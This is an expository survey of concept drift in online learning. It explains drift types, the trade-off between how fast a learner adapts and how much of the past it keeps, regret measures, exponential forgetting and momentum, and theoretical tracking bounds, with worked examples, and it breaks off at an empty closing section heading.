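# Concept drift in online learning: how fast a learner adapts and how much of the past it keeps

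## What changes, what the learner sees and how it is scored

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a learner's inputs and the target it predicts. For a spam filter, the inputs might be the words of an email and the target whether the email is spam. A filter that sorted mail well in January can sort it badly in June with no fault in its code, because spammers have changed their wording or the user no longer wants a newsletter they used to welcome. Fraud detection and sales forecasting have the same problem.

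Research on concept drift goes back to *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986), which examines how a learner can tell whether a prediction failed by chance or because the concept has begun to drift. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) traced drift to circumstances that affect the target but are missing from the inputs. For example, a weather rule that uses only today's readings leaves out the season.

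### The online loop

An online learner repeatedly predicts, sees the answer and updates. A spam filter, for example, turns each incoming message into inputs X (the words, the sender, the number of links) and predicts a label. The user then moves the message to the junk folder or leaves it, which supplies the true label Y, and the filter adjusts its model. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, write the update as L<sub>t+1</sub> = train((X<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>), L<sub>t</sub>), so the new model depends on the latest example and the old model. Some learners also keep past examples and train on them again.

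Ordinary statistical learning has a training phase followed by a test phase, and its theory assumes that all the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, in his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), points out that online learning doesn't need this assumption. The data may come from any source, including an opponent who picks them to make the learner fail, much as a spammer does.

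In practice, feedback is less complete and less prompt than in the loop. Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter that gets feedback from its user only on messages that reach the inbox, so it never learns which legitimate messages it blocked. In credit scoring, the true label is whether the borrower went bankrupt within the year, so it arrives a year after the prediction. Most research on drift nevertheless assumes that the true label is available immediately.

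### Drift in the relation and drift in the inputs

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the inputs. Gama and colleagues give the example of the phrase "Facebook support", which marked legitimate mail until spammers began to use it. Suppose 5% of messages with the phrase were spam in spring and 70% in autumn. A spam filter should now make the opposite prediction for these messages, but the spring examples bias it toward the old one.

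P(X), the distribution of the inputs, can change while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a user who starts renovating a house receives many more invoices, but what makes an invoice genuine has not changed. The old examples remain correct, but too few of them may resemble the messages that now arrive, so an imperfect filter can become less accurate. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather model trained on autumn data and then used in winter. More winter data would fix the problem, and the model would not need to forget what it learned from autumn.

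The term "concept drift" is used loosely in the literature. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y|X), which includes the renovated house. Many authors call a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Abrupt drift is a sudden change to a new relation, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently. Gradual drift is a slow change, as when the old sensor wears out and its readings slip a little each week. Some surveys call this steady change "incremental" and reserve "gradual" for a period in which the old and new relations alternate. For example, a reader whose interest is shifting from news about houses to news about holiday homes may keep going back to the former. Recurring drift is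 a return to an earlier relation, such as the spending habits of each holiday season. A single odd reading is an outlier, and a learner should not adapt to it.

No learner can follow every kind of change. Widmer and Kubat cite an extreme case from learning theory in which the concept switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. Past examples then carry no information about the next answer, and no learner does better than a coin toss. Adaptation is possible only where something limits how far or how often the concept changes.

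### How much of the past to use

Adding older data to the few recent examples reduces noise, but the older data may be out of date. A spam filter that classifies a phrase by its last three appearances will change the classification whenever two of them happen to be atypical, while one that uses the last three thousand will keep the old classification long after spammers have adopted the phrase. The learner should use all the data if there is no drift, and the latest example would be enough if there were no noise.

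At one extreme, a full-memory learner gives all past observations equal weight. It adapts only as new data dilute the old, which takes longer the more data it has seen. Schlimmer and Granger observed this in their program STAGGER, which kept running counts of how well each candidate rule had predicted. They changed the target concept twice during a run, and after each change STAGGER's accuracy fell and then recovered. When they gave it more than four times as much training on each concept, recovery took considerably longer. They did not consider this a defect, because animals are also harder to retrain after long training.

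The memoryless learner, at the other extreme, predicts from the latest observation alone. Forecasters use this rule, that tomorrow will look like today, as a baseline that more complex methods should beat. It recovers from an abrupt change after one mistake, but it also copies every chance error into its next prediction. A short-window learner, refitted from scratch on a small fixed number of recent observations, falls between the two extremes. So does a learner that reduces the weight of old data by a constant fraction at each step, which forgets gradually instead of dropping observations at a cutoff.

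All of these forget at a pace fixed in advance, whether or not anything is changing. An adaptive learner adjusts how much of the past it uses according to the data, for instance by shortening its window when its recent accuracy falls. In principle, it can be stable when nothing is changing and still adapt quickly after a change. But it has to detect changes from noisy errors, so it can mistake noise for a change or miss a real one.

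### Prequential scoring

Cross-validation, the usual way to test a predictor, splits the data at random into training and test parts. On a drifting stream, this mixes past and future examples, and their order matters. Schlimmer and Granger explain why with a fox hunting rabbits. If all the white rabbits come before all the brown ones, the fox should replace "white" with "brown" in its idea of prey. If the same rabbits come mixed together, it should learn "white or brown".

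Prequential scoring (from "predictive" and "sequential") keeps the items in order. The learner predicts each item before training on it, and the tester adds up the losses. Each item is therefore used first to test the learner on unseen data and then to train it. The running average can hide a sudden drop in accuracy. A filter that gets 950 of its first 1,000 messages right and then 50 of the next 100 has a running accuracy of 91%, but only 50% over the last 100. Gama and colleagues therefore describe versions that average over a sliding window or fade out old losses. They also warn that a prequential test runs the stream once in a single order, so a method's settings may suit only that order.

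### Regret and dynamic regret

A total loss means little until one knows how hard the stream was. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a stated comparison strategy, the comparator. In the standard version the comparator is the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{u}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u)$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the learner's choice at step t, f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) the loss it incurs, and u a single choice held for all T steps.

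When the correct answer changes over time, even the best fixed choice may be poor. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for five steps and then 1 for five steps, with a loss of one for each mistake. Always answering 0 has a total loss of five, and so does always answering 1. The table shows three learners that start by predicting 0. The full-memory learner predicts the majority of all past answers, the short-window learner predicts the majority of the last three, and the memoryless learner predicts the last answer.

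| Learner | Predictions | Mistakes | Regret against best fixed choice | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 00000 11111 | | | |
| Full-memory | 00000 00000 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Short-window (three) | 00000 00111 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Memoryless | 00000 01111 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The full-memory learner has zero regret against the best fixed choice, even though it is wrong at every step after the change. With 500 zeros followed by 500 ones, it would make 500 mistakes in a row and still have zero regret. The other two learners have negative regret because they make fewer mistakes than the best fixed choice, which is a poor benchmark for this sequence.

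The last column uses dynamic regret, which lets the comparator change over time:

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\, f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t) \,\bigr]$$

Here u<sub>t</sub> is the comparator's choice at step t.

In the table, the comparator answers 0 for five steps and 1 for five, and makes no mistakes. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (*Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, 2018) credit this general form to Zinkevich (*Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, 2003). Ordinary regret is the special case in which all the u<sub>t</sub> are equal.

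Much of the literature uses the best choice at each step as the comparator, which can be badly misleading when the data are noisy. Suppose the right answer is always 0 but chance flips two of the ten observations, giving 00100 00100. The full-memory learner makes two mistakes, which no learner could have avoided, and the memoryless learner makes four. The best choice at each step makes none, because it follows the flipped answers too, so the full-memory learner has a dynamic regret of two. Zhang and colleagues object that minimizing dynamic regret against this comparator leads to overfitting the noise, and *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) repeats the warning.

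A report of dynamic regret therefore needs to state how much the comparator moves. The usual measure is the path length P<sub>T</sub>, the sum of the distances between the comparator's successive choices. It is 1 for the comparator in the table, which moves once, and 4 for the one that matches the two flipped answers. Zhang and colleagues proved that for convex losses, which include squared error, no algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret of smaller order than √(T(1 + P<sub>T</sub>)), and they gave an algorithm that attains this order. If the comparator moves a fixed distance at every step, P<sub>T</sub> and the bound both grow in proportion to T, so the guarantee per step no longer improves with time.

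### Bayes' rule, the posterior and log loss

Many learners predict with probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, which for classification is P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X). Suppose that 40% of mail is spam, and that the word "prize" occurs in 30% of spam and 5% of other mail. Spam with the word makes up 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of all mail, and other mail with the word 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%. A message with the word is then spam with probability 12/15 = 0.8. If spam falls to 20% of mail and nothing else changes, the two shares become 6% and 4%, and the probability drops to 0.6. P(Y|X) has drifted even though the wording of spam, P(X|Y), has not changed.

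The same rule applies to hypotheses about the world, and the probabilities it gives after the data are seen are called the posterior. Suppose hypothesis A is that 80% of messages with a certain word are spam, and hypothesis B is that only 20% are. A learner with no initial preference gives each a probability of 0.5. After one spam message with the word, it multiplies each 0.5 by the probability of spam under that hypothesis, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, and then rescales these to sum to one, which gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The arithmetic is easier in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The log odds start at 0, each spam message adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and each legitimate message subtracts 1.39. Three spam messages and one legitimate one, in any order, give 2.77, or odds of 16 to 1 for A. The learner has full memory, since old messages count as much as new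 ones, so it can be slow to recover after a change.

Log loss scores such a forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened, in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2. With a posterior of 0.8 for A, the learner gives the next message containing the word a spam probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The loss is 0.39 nats if the message is spam and 1.14 if it is legitimate. A forecast of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit, either way. If the learner gave a probability of 0.01 to what happened, the loss is 4.6 nats, and if it gave a probability of 0, the loss is infinite. Log loss therefore penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily than a count of mistakes does.

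A learner's total log loss over a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. For the Bayesian learner, this probability is the average of the probabilities A and B gave, so it is at least half of what the better hypothesis gave. The learner's regret against the better hypothesis therefore never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however long the data run and whatever produced them. This bound applies to a comparator that keeps one hypothesis throughout. Against a comparator that uses A while A is true and switches to B when the relation changes, the learner's regret can grow in proportion to the length of the data.

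## Following a drifting average and choosing how much past to use

The simplest drifting stream has no inputs. Each observation is a hidden mean plus random noise, and the learner predicts the next observation. For example, a bakery might forecast tomorrow's bread sales while demand slowly rises. Suppose the mean rises by d at each step, and the noise is independent from step to step with standard deviation s.

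### The error of a moving average

A short-window learner can predict with the average of the last w observations. Averaging w independent errors divides their variance by w, so noise contributes s²/w to the squared error. The average also lags behind the trend. The newest observation is one step older than the value to be forecast, so its mean is too low by d. The oldest is w steps older, and its mean is too low by wd. The average age is (1 + 2 + … + w)/w = (w+1)/2, so the forecast is too low by d(w+1)/2. Squaring this bias and adding the variance gives the expected squared error:

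$$E(w) = \frac{s^2}{w} + \frac{d^2(w+1)^2}{4}$$

This is the distance to the next mean. The next observation has noise of its own, which adds s² for every learner alike.

A longer window reduces the noise part of the error and increases the lag part. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives w²(w+1) = 2s²/d². Since w+1 is close to w for all but very short windows, the best window is about (2s²/d²)^(1/3). With s = 1 and d = 0.01, this is the cube root of 20,000, or about 27.

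| Window w | Noise part | Lag part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0.082 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 54 | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25.05 | 25.05 |

A window of 1,000 almost eliminates the noise, but its average lags the current mean by five units, which is five times the standard deviation of the noise. A learner that keeps all its data has the same lag after 1,000 steps and falls further behind with each step. Halving or doubling the best window raises the error by roughly half, so rough estimates of the drift rate d and the noise level s are good enough.

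Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, compared moving averages of different lengths on a series of about 100 values that fluctuates around a slowly changing level. The root mean squared forecast error was 122 for a window of one value, 104 for three, 102 for five, 104 for nine and 118 for nineteen. Always forecasting the average of the whole series gave an error of 121. Nau treats windows of three, five and nine as equally good and advises choosing between them on other grounds, such as how much the forecast jumps about.

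Because of the cube root, the best window changes less than the drift does. If the mean moves eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to about a quarter and the error rises about fourfold. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives the same rule for bounded observations whose mean moves by at most Δ per step in either direction. The best window is of order Δ^(−2/3), and their procedure comes close to it without knowing Δ, by choosing the window from the data.

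### When the latest observation is enough

The memoryless learner has a window of one and a squared error of s² + d². A window of two has a squared error of s²/2 + 9d²/4. The memoryless learner is better when 5d²/4 exceeds s²/2, or when d exceeds √0.4 × s, about 0.63s. It then also beats every longer window, because E(w) has a single minimum and rises after it. If the bakery's daily sales vary randomly by 10 loaves, yesterday's sales alone give the best moving-average forecast only when the trend exceeds about 6.3 loaves a day.

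Such a short memory is even harder to justify when the mean wanders up and down at random, because the movements partly cancel out. If each step is random with mean zero and standard deviation d, the lag part of the error becomes d²(w+1)(2w+1)/(6w), or roughly d²w/3. For s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window is then about 173 observations, with an error of 0.012. The memoryless learner beats a window of two only if d exceeds 1.41s. The best memory length therefore depends on whether the movements keep going in the same direction, as well as on their size.

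### Exponential forgetting and the step size

Exponential forgetting has no cutoff. After each observation x, the learner moves its estimate m a fraction a of the way toward x:

$$m \leftarrow m + a\,(x - m)$$

The fraction a is the forgetting rate, which engineers also call the step size. An observation has weight a when it arrives, and that weight is multiplied by 1−a at each later step. With a = 1 the learner keeps only the latest observation, and as a approaches 0 it stops learning. The learner stores only one number, its current estimate, whereas a moving average needs the last w observations.

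The noise variance of the estimate is s² times the sum of the squared weights, or s²a/(2−a). The average age of the data is 1/a steps, so the forecast lags a steady trend of d per step by d/a. The textbook chapter *Time Series and Forecasting* (2002) gives 2/(w+1) as the rate that matches a window of w in both noise variance and lag. A rate of 0.1 thus corresponds to a window of 19, and a rate of 0.01 to a window of 199.

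For small a, the squared error is about s²a/2 + d²/a², which is lowest at a = (4d²/s²)^(1/3). In the running example, the best rate is 0.074, which gives an error of 0.057, the same as the best window's. Singh (2026) derived the same cube root for regression, where the learner follows many coefficients, in *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge*. The noise term grows with the effective number of coefficients, so with eight times as many coefficients and the same total drift, the best rate is half as high. For a mean that wanders at random, the best rate is about d/s, the rate that a Kalman filter with the correct s and d converges to.

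### Quiet stretches and jumps

If the mean jumps by J and then stays constant, the estimate is off by J(1−a)^k after k new observations. The error falls to a tenth of the jump in 22 steps at a = 0.1 and in 230 steps at a = 0.01. While the mean is constant, the lower rate is much better, because its noise variance is 0.005s², about a tenth of the 0.053s² at a = 0.1.

Suppose that s = 1 and the mean jumps by J = 3 at the start of a stretch of 10,000 steps, then stays constant. The jump adds J²/(a(2−a)) to the total squared error, and noise adds a/(2−a) at every step.

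| Learner | Error from the jump | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.1 | 47 | 526 | 574 |
| Rate 0.03 | 152 | 152 | 305 |
| Rate 0.01 | 452 | 50 | 503 |
| Restart at the jump, then equal weights | 9 | 10 | 19 |

For a quiet stretch of N steps, the best fixed rate is about J/(s√N), which is 0.03 here. Its total error is 16 times that of a learner that discards its data at the jump and then weights all new observations equally. That learner would have to know when the jump happened, and choosing the best fixed rate requires knowing J and N in advance. If the quiet stretch were a hundred times as long, the best rate would be a tenth as high.

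Kuncheva and Žliobaitė, in *On the Window Size for Classification in Changing Environments*, found the same square-root relationship for a classifier retrained on a moving window. When a period contains one sudden change, the best fixed window grows with the square root of the period's length. In their example, two overlapping bell-shaped classes both shift sideways, and the error rate jumps from 31% to 38%. For a period of 200 steps, the formula gives a best window of 22, and a more exact calculation gives 26. For 20,000 steps, the formula would give about 220.

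The same conflict arises when a gradual change starts and stops. *Time Series and Forecasting* includes a simulated series whose mean stays at 10 for 20 steps, climbs by one at each step until it reaches 20, and then stays there. When the mean first reaches 20, the average of the last five observations has an expected value of 18, while the average of the last twenty has an expected value of only 12.75. The longer average is steadier on the flat parts.

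Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, covers any mixture of jumps and slow movement by adding up the squared movements of the target. A single jump of 3 contributes 9 to this sum, W, while the same rise spread evenly over 10,000 steps contributes only 0.0009. In the case of a drifting mean with a correct initial estimate, the total squared error over T steps is at most

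$$\frac{s^2 a\,T}{2-a} + \frac{W}{a^2}$$

For a steady drift, this is T times the error derived above. With a well-chosen rate, the bound is of order (s²T)^(2/3) W^(1/3). Khodadadian also proved that, over a wide range of W, no method can guarantee a lower order, even if it sees the whole series before estimating. When the noise is correlated from step to step, averaging removes less of it. If half of each error carries over to the next step, the best rate falls by about 30% and the unavoidable error roughly doubles.

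This lower bound concerns the worst series with a given W, and many series are much easier. In the example with one jump, Khodadadian's guarantee for a tuned fixed rate is about 1,900, a hundred times the error of the learner that restarts at the jump. A fixed rate is therefore close to optimal for the worst-case target, but it loses much accuracy when the target moves rarely and by large amounts.

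### When to replace a classifier after a sudden change

Restarting is nearly free for an average, since a single new observation already gives a usable estimate. A classifier with many parameters needs more data, and until it has them the outdated classifier may be more accurate. Žliobaitė and Kuncheva (2010), in *Theoretical Window Size for Classification in the Presence of Sudden Concept Drift*, worked out when to switch. A classifier trained on N examples has an error rate of about E + f/N, where E is its error rate with unlimited data and f depends on the type of classifier and the data. The old classifier has some fixed error rate E<sub>old</sub> on the new data. The two are equally accurate when

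$$N^* = \frac{f}{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 30% of messages after spammers change their wording, a fully retrained filter would misclassify 20%, and f is 2. The new filter misclassifies 40% after 10 messages, 30% after 20 and 25% after 40, so the switch should come after 20 messages.

In Žliobaitė and Kuncheva's example with five features, N\* is 42. By their formulas, the old classifier is wrong on about 43.5% of the new data and the best new one on 39.7%, so there is little to gain from a hasty switch. If the centers of the two classes move apart symmetrically, the old dividing line is still the best one, so there is never a reason to switch. If the classes swap places, the old classifier is worse than chance and the learner should drop it at once. Small changes are harder to detect, but they have a larger N\*, so a late alarm often does no harm.

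They tested the rule with a simple classifier that assigns each item to the class with the nearest average. They gave the learner the times of the changes, so the experiment did not test whether it could detect them. The table gives error rates in percent. They created drift in the votes and radar sets, which are real data, by swapping features every 50 items.

| Data | Never update | Update, never forget | Restart at the change | Switch at N\* |
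|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell-shaped classes | 20.5 | 19.5 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| STAGGER rules | 48.9 | 31.0 | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| Rotating boundary | 51.4 | 31.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Moving threshold | 11.1 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Votes in Congress | 15.0 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Radar signals | 28.6 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 26.5 |

Switching at N\* was best or tied for best on five of the six sets, though often by a small margin. It lost on the STAGGER rules, which have no noise and differ greatly from one another, so a new classifier was useful almost immediately. On three sets, a classifier that never forgot anything beat one that restarted at each change. Restarting can therefore be worse than ignoring a real change if the change is small and the next one comes before the new classifier has enough data. The difference between restarting and switching at N\* would shrink with long gaps between changes, since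 it arises only in the first few dozen items after each change.

### Matching the forgetting rate to the model

Fast forgetting leaves little data to learn from, and complex models need more data than simple ones, so the best model may depend on the speed of the drift. In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that faster drift calls for faster forgetting, and that faster forgetting calls for models with lower variance, meaning models whose predictions depend less on which examples they happened to train on. Such models usually have higher bias because they are too simple to represent the true relation. The combinations with the lowest error would then form a "sweet path", from slow drift with long memory and a complex model to fast drift with short memory and a simple one.

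Zaidi and colleagues used three related classifiers. Naive Bayes treats the inputs as independent within each class, so it has few probabilities to estimate. A1DE also allows each input to depend on one other input, and A2DE on two, which makes them more flexible but requires many more estimates. They generated streams of 5,000 items with 200 yes-or-no inputs, 100 of which were noise. Every ten steps, they raised or lowered the probabilities behind half of the informative inputs by 0.05 (fast drift), 0.01 (medium) or 0.0005 (slow). They ran each classifier with windows of 20, 50 and 500 items, and with three rates of exponential forgetting. The table shows prequential error rates in percent, each with the best of the three windows, averaged over at least 100 runs.

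| Drift | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25.3 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Medium | 5.3 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Slow | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The simplest model was best under fast drift, with a window of 20, and the intermediate model was best under medium drift, with a window of 50. The most complex model was best under slow drift, but by a very small margin. Using exponential forgetting instead of a window did not change which model was best at each speed.

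Contrary to the hypotheses, A1DE and A2DE did better under fast drift with slow forgetting than with fast forgetting. Zaidi and colleagues explain that two of the inputs never drifted, and a long memory helped these complex models estimate those two well, while no window was good enough for the rest. In effect, the models relied on the two stable inputs. A single forgetting rate is therefore also a compromise between inputs that drift and inputs that do not.

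The evidence for the sweet path is suggestive but thin. Zaidi and colleagues chose the three drift speeds from a wider range because the differences were clear at those speeds. At a drift speed of 0.02, it was harder to say which forgetting rate was best. The best of their simple classifiers beat all twelve established methods on three of four real data sets, including a large set of airline delays, where its error rate was 32.7% against 33.4% for the best established method. But they had tried many forgetting rates on the same data and left the settings of the established methods untuned, and they acknowledge that tuning could have helped those methods.

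### Least-mean-squares updates with momentum

Exponential forgetting extends to predictions from several inputs. The least-mean-squares (LMS) rule, which engineers use to cancel echoes and noise, predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs. After each observation, it changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. With a single input that always equals 1, this is the update for m given above. LMS is a form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Practitioners often add momentum to it, which means that each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous change.

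When a learner follows a steady trend, momentum has little effect beyond that of a larger step size. For the drifting average, the lag is d(1−β)/a, so a step size of 0.01 with β = 0.9 gives the same lag as a step size of 0.1 without momentum. The noise variance is also nearly the same, at 0.050s² with momentum and 0.053s² without. The two learners respond differently to a jump. Ten observations later, the learner with momentum still has 62% of the error, compared with 35% for the one without. The learner with momentum then speeds up, and about 35 steps after the jump it has overshot the new mean by 15% of the jump's size.

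Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, studied this for a broad class of losses that includes squared error. Without momentum, the long-run error is the sum of a drift term inversely proportional to the square of the step size and a noise term proportional to the step size. The best step size is again a cube root of drift squared over noise. In their bound, momentum multiplies the noise term by 1/(1−β), and the guarantee holds only for step sizes below a limit that shrinks with (1−β)². At β = 0.9, that limit is a hundredth of its value without momentum. They also proved that learners within such a limit must follow outdated gradients for a period after a change, and that this period lengthens as β approaches 1. In their simulations, which ranged from simple regression to a small neural network, more momentum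 and faster drift made tracking worse, while plain gradient descent performed comparatively well.

Jin, Zheng and Guo (2026), in *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity*, reach a more favorable view of momentum, mainly because their theory limits the momentum β to at most a constant multiple of the step size a. Earlier analyses mostly assumed steady input statistics and fixed true weights, but this one requires only that the inputs vary enough to determine every weight. If the drift and the noise are merely bounded, the error in the weights is at most of order drift/a + noise. If both average out to zero over time, the error is of order drift/√a + noise × √a. The drift term is smaller in this case because the learner lags less behind a target that wanders at random.

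In one simulation, six weights jumped every 100 steps, and LMS with momentum recovered faster than LMS without it. Both used a step size of 0.1, and the momentum was 0.099. By the calculation for the drifting average, that much momentum has the same effect as raising the step size to about 0.11, so some or all of the gain could come from the larger effective step. Running plain LMS at 0.11 would have tested this.

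Jin and colleagues also filtered airport noise out of 30 speech recordings. When the speech was 5 decibels louder than the noise, momentum improved the gain in sound quality from 7.86 to 7.91 decibels, and at 15 decibels from 5.69 to 5.79. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between recordings, which had standard deviations from 1.5 to almost 9 decibels. A more elaborate method, recursive least squares with a forgetting rate of 0.001, gained only about 3 to 4 decibels, possibly because its memory was too long for sounds that change so quickly. When speech and noise were equally loud, the result first improved and then got worse as they increased the momentum.

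## Learning a classification rule that keeps changing

A learner chooses its classification rule from a set, such as all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points, and it needs more examples when the set is richer. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, Helmbold and Long (1991) asked how accurate any learner can be if the correct rule keeps changing. In their model, the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an opponent fixes the sequence of correct rules in advance. Each rule may disagree with the previous one on at most a fraction D of inputs. If the inputs are emails and D = 0.0001, the correct label can change for at most one message in 10,000 between one email and the next, and for up to a tenth of all mail over 1,000 emails.

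The answer depends on D and on the VC dimension v of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for rules that flag every payment above some threshold, 3 for straight lines in the plane, and d + 1 for linear rules with d input variables.

### The two error rates

Suppose first that every label follows the current rule exactly. If that rule never moved, the learner could discard any candidate that had made a mistake. A candidate that is wrong on 1% of inputs survives 100 examples with a probability of 37%, but survives 1,000 with a probability of only 0.004%. A richer class has more candidates that might survive by luck, so after m examples the survivors have an error of order v/m, apart from a logarithm. Drift adds to this, because the oldest label in a window of m examples may follow a rule that differs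 from the current one on a fraction mD of inputs. The total is of order

$$\frac{v}{m} + mD$$

The two terms are equal at m = √(v/D), which gives an error of about √(vD).

In general, labels are noisy, and perhaps no rule in the class is right. The learner can then only pick the rule with the fewest mistakes in its window and hope to come close to the best one in the class. Chance moves each rule's observed error rate by an amount of order 1/√m, so it takes on the order of 10,000 examples to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 31%. The error above that of the best rule is of order

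$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{m}} + mD$$

These terms correspond to the noise and the lag of a moving average. The window that balances them is again a cube root, (v/D²)^(1/3), and gives an error of about (vD)^(1/3). The table shows both cases for v = 10 and D = 0.0001, leaving out constant factors.

| Case | Best window | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free labels, correct rule in the class | 316 | 0.03 |
| General case (error above the best rule's) | 1,000 | 0.1 |

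If the drift were eight times slower, the error would fall to about a third of its original value in the noise-free case, but only to half in the general case.

### Why no learner does much better

In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (1994), Helmbold and Long determined the noise-free rate almost exactly. They analyzed a learner that predicts with whichever rule disagrees with the fewest recent examples, and proved that it keeps its error below e as long as D is at most a constant times e²/(v ln(1/e)). Its error is therefore at most about √(vD) times a logarithmic factor. They also proved that for linear rules and axis-parallel boxes, no learner can keep its error below e if D exceeds a constant times e²/v, however much computing power it has.

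Their argument for this limit uses water trucks. Suppose ten trucks start down ten dusty roads, each equally likely to be spraying water or empty. At every step, each truck covers 0.01% of its road, and the learner must predict whether a randomly chosen point is wet. The possible patterns of wet road have a VC dimension of 10, and at most 0.01% of the road changes per step. After 316 steps the trucks have covered 3.2% of the roads, so the next point has a 3.2% chance of lying behind a truck. The learner knows whether that truck is spraying only if an earlier point fell behind it. The chance that none did is about 61%, and in that case the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time. The probability of a mistake is therefore at least 0.032 × 0.61 × 0.5, or about 1%. A longer history would not help, since the trucks may have been parked until 316 steps ago.

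For the general case, Helmbold and Long showed in 1991 that a drift of order e³/(v ln(1/e)) is tolerable. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved this for a broader model in which the inputs may drift as well as the labels. They also proved that no learner can tolerate more than order e³/v, so the error must grow at least as the cube root of the drift rate. Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed the remaining logarithms from the guarantees.

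Even with noisy labels, the error can follow a square root rather than a cube root. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied labels that follow a rule in the class, except that chance flips each label with probability at most η < 1/2. The best possible error above the unavoidable noise is then about √(vD/(1−2η)), again apart from logarithms. With a third of labels flipped, v = 10 and D = 0.0001, this is 0.055, compared with 0.03 without noise and 0.1 in the general case. Two rules get different scores only on inputs where they disagree, so a nearly correct rule has few chances to outscore the true one by luck. When no rule in the class is correct, two rules that disagree on many inputs can be almost equally good, and luck can easily reverse their order.

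The known method that reaches this lower error can take exponential time. Ma and colleagues also built a fast algorithm for linear rules, assuming that no input lies too close to the boundary, and its error grows with the cube root of D. They give evidence that no fast algorithm can do better, even though the data would allow an error that grows with the square root of D. This evidence depends on a conjecture that a certain family of polynomial tests is as powerful as any fast algorithm for problems of this type.

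### Drift at a varying speed

A single limit D on every step poorly describes a rule that moves quickly in some months and hardly at all in others. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, allow a different limit at every step, including occasional steps at which the whole rule may change. They assume noise-free labels and inputs from a fixed distribution. Their learner chooses its window from the data, so it does not need to know the limits.

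The method counts mistakes. Old labels follow old rules, so the current rule disagrees with some of them. With D = 0.0001, it disagrees on average with up to 5 of the last 316 labels, 50 of the last 1,000 and 5,000 of the last 10,000. This number grows with the square of the window length, so it is small compared with v for short windows but soon becomes far larger. At each step, the learner finds the longest window on which a single rule makes at most about v mistakes, ignoring logarithms and a constant. The rule must also pass this test on every shorter window, so that good results on old data can't offset recent mistakes. The current rule passes on the window that a learner who knew the drift would use, so the chosen window is at least that long. The learner predicts with the rule that does best on these tests, and Hanneke and colleagues proved that its error is close to that of the learner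 who knows the drift.

If the total drift grows more slowly than the number of steps, the learner's share of mistakes goes to zero. For example, suppose the rule changes completely at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps it has changed 20 times, and the gaps between changes are long enough that the learner has an accurate rule most of the time. For straight lines through the center of a circle, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the condition is also necessary. In their proof, an opponent tosses a coin at each step to decide which way the line turns, so the learner cannot know the latest turn before it predicts.

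They also found a fast algorithm for linear rules when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Its error is of order √(vD), ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas earlier fast algorithms had errors of order v√D or (vD)^(1/4). For v = 10 and D = 0.0001, these expressions equal 0.03, 0.1 and 0.18. After a short start-up phase in each round of training, the algorithm needs labels only for inputs near its current boundary. It therefore suits applications where each label costs money, such as fraud detection when a person has to investigate each case.

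### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

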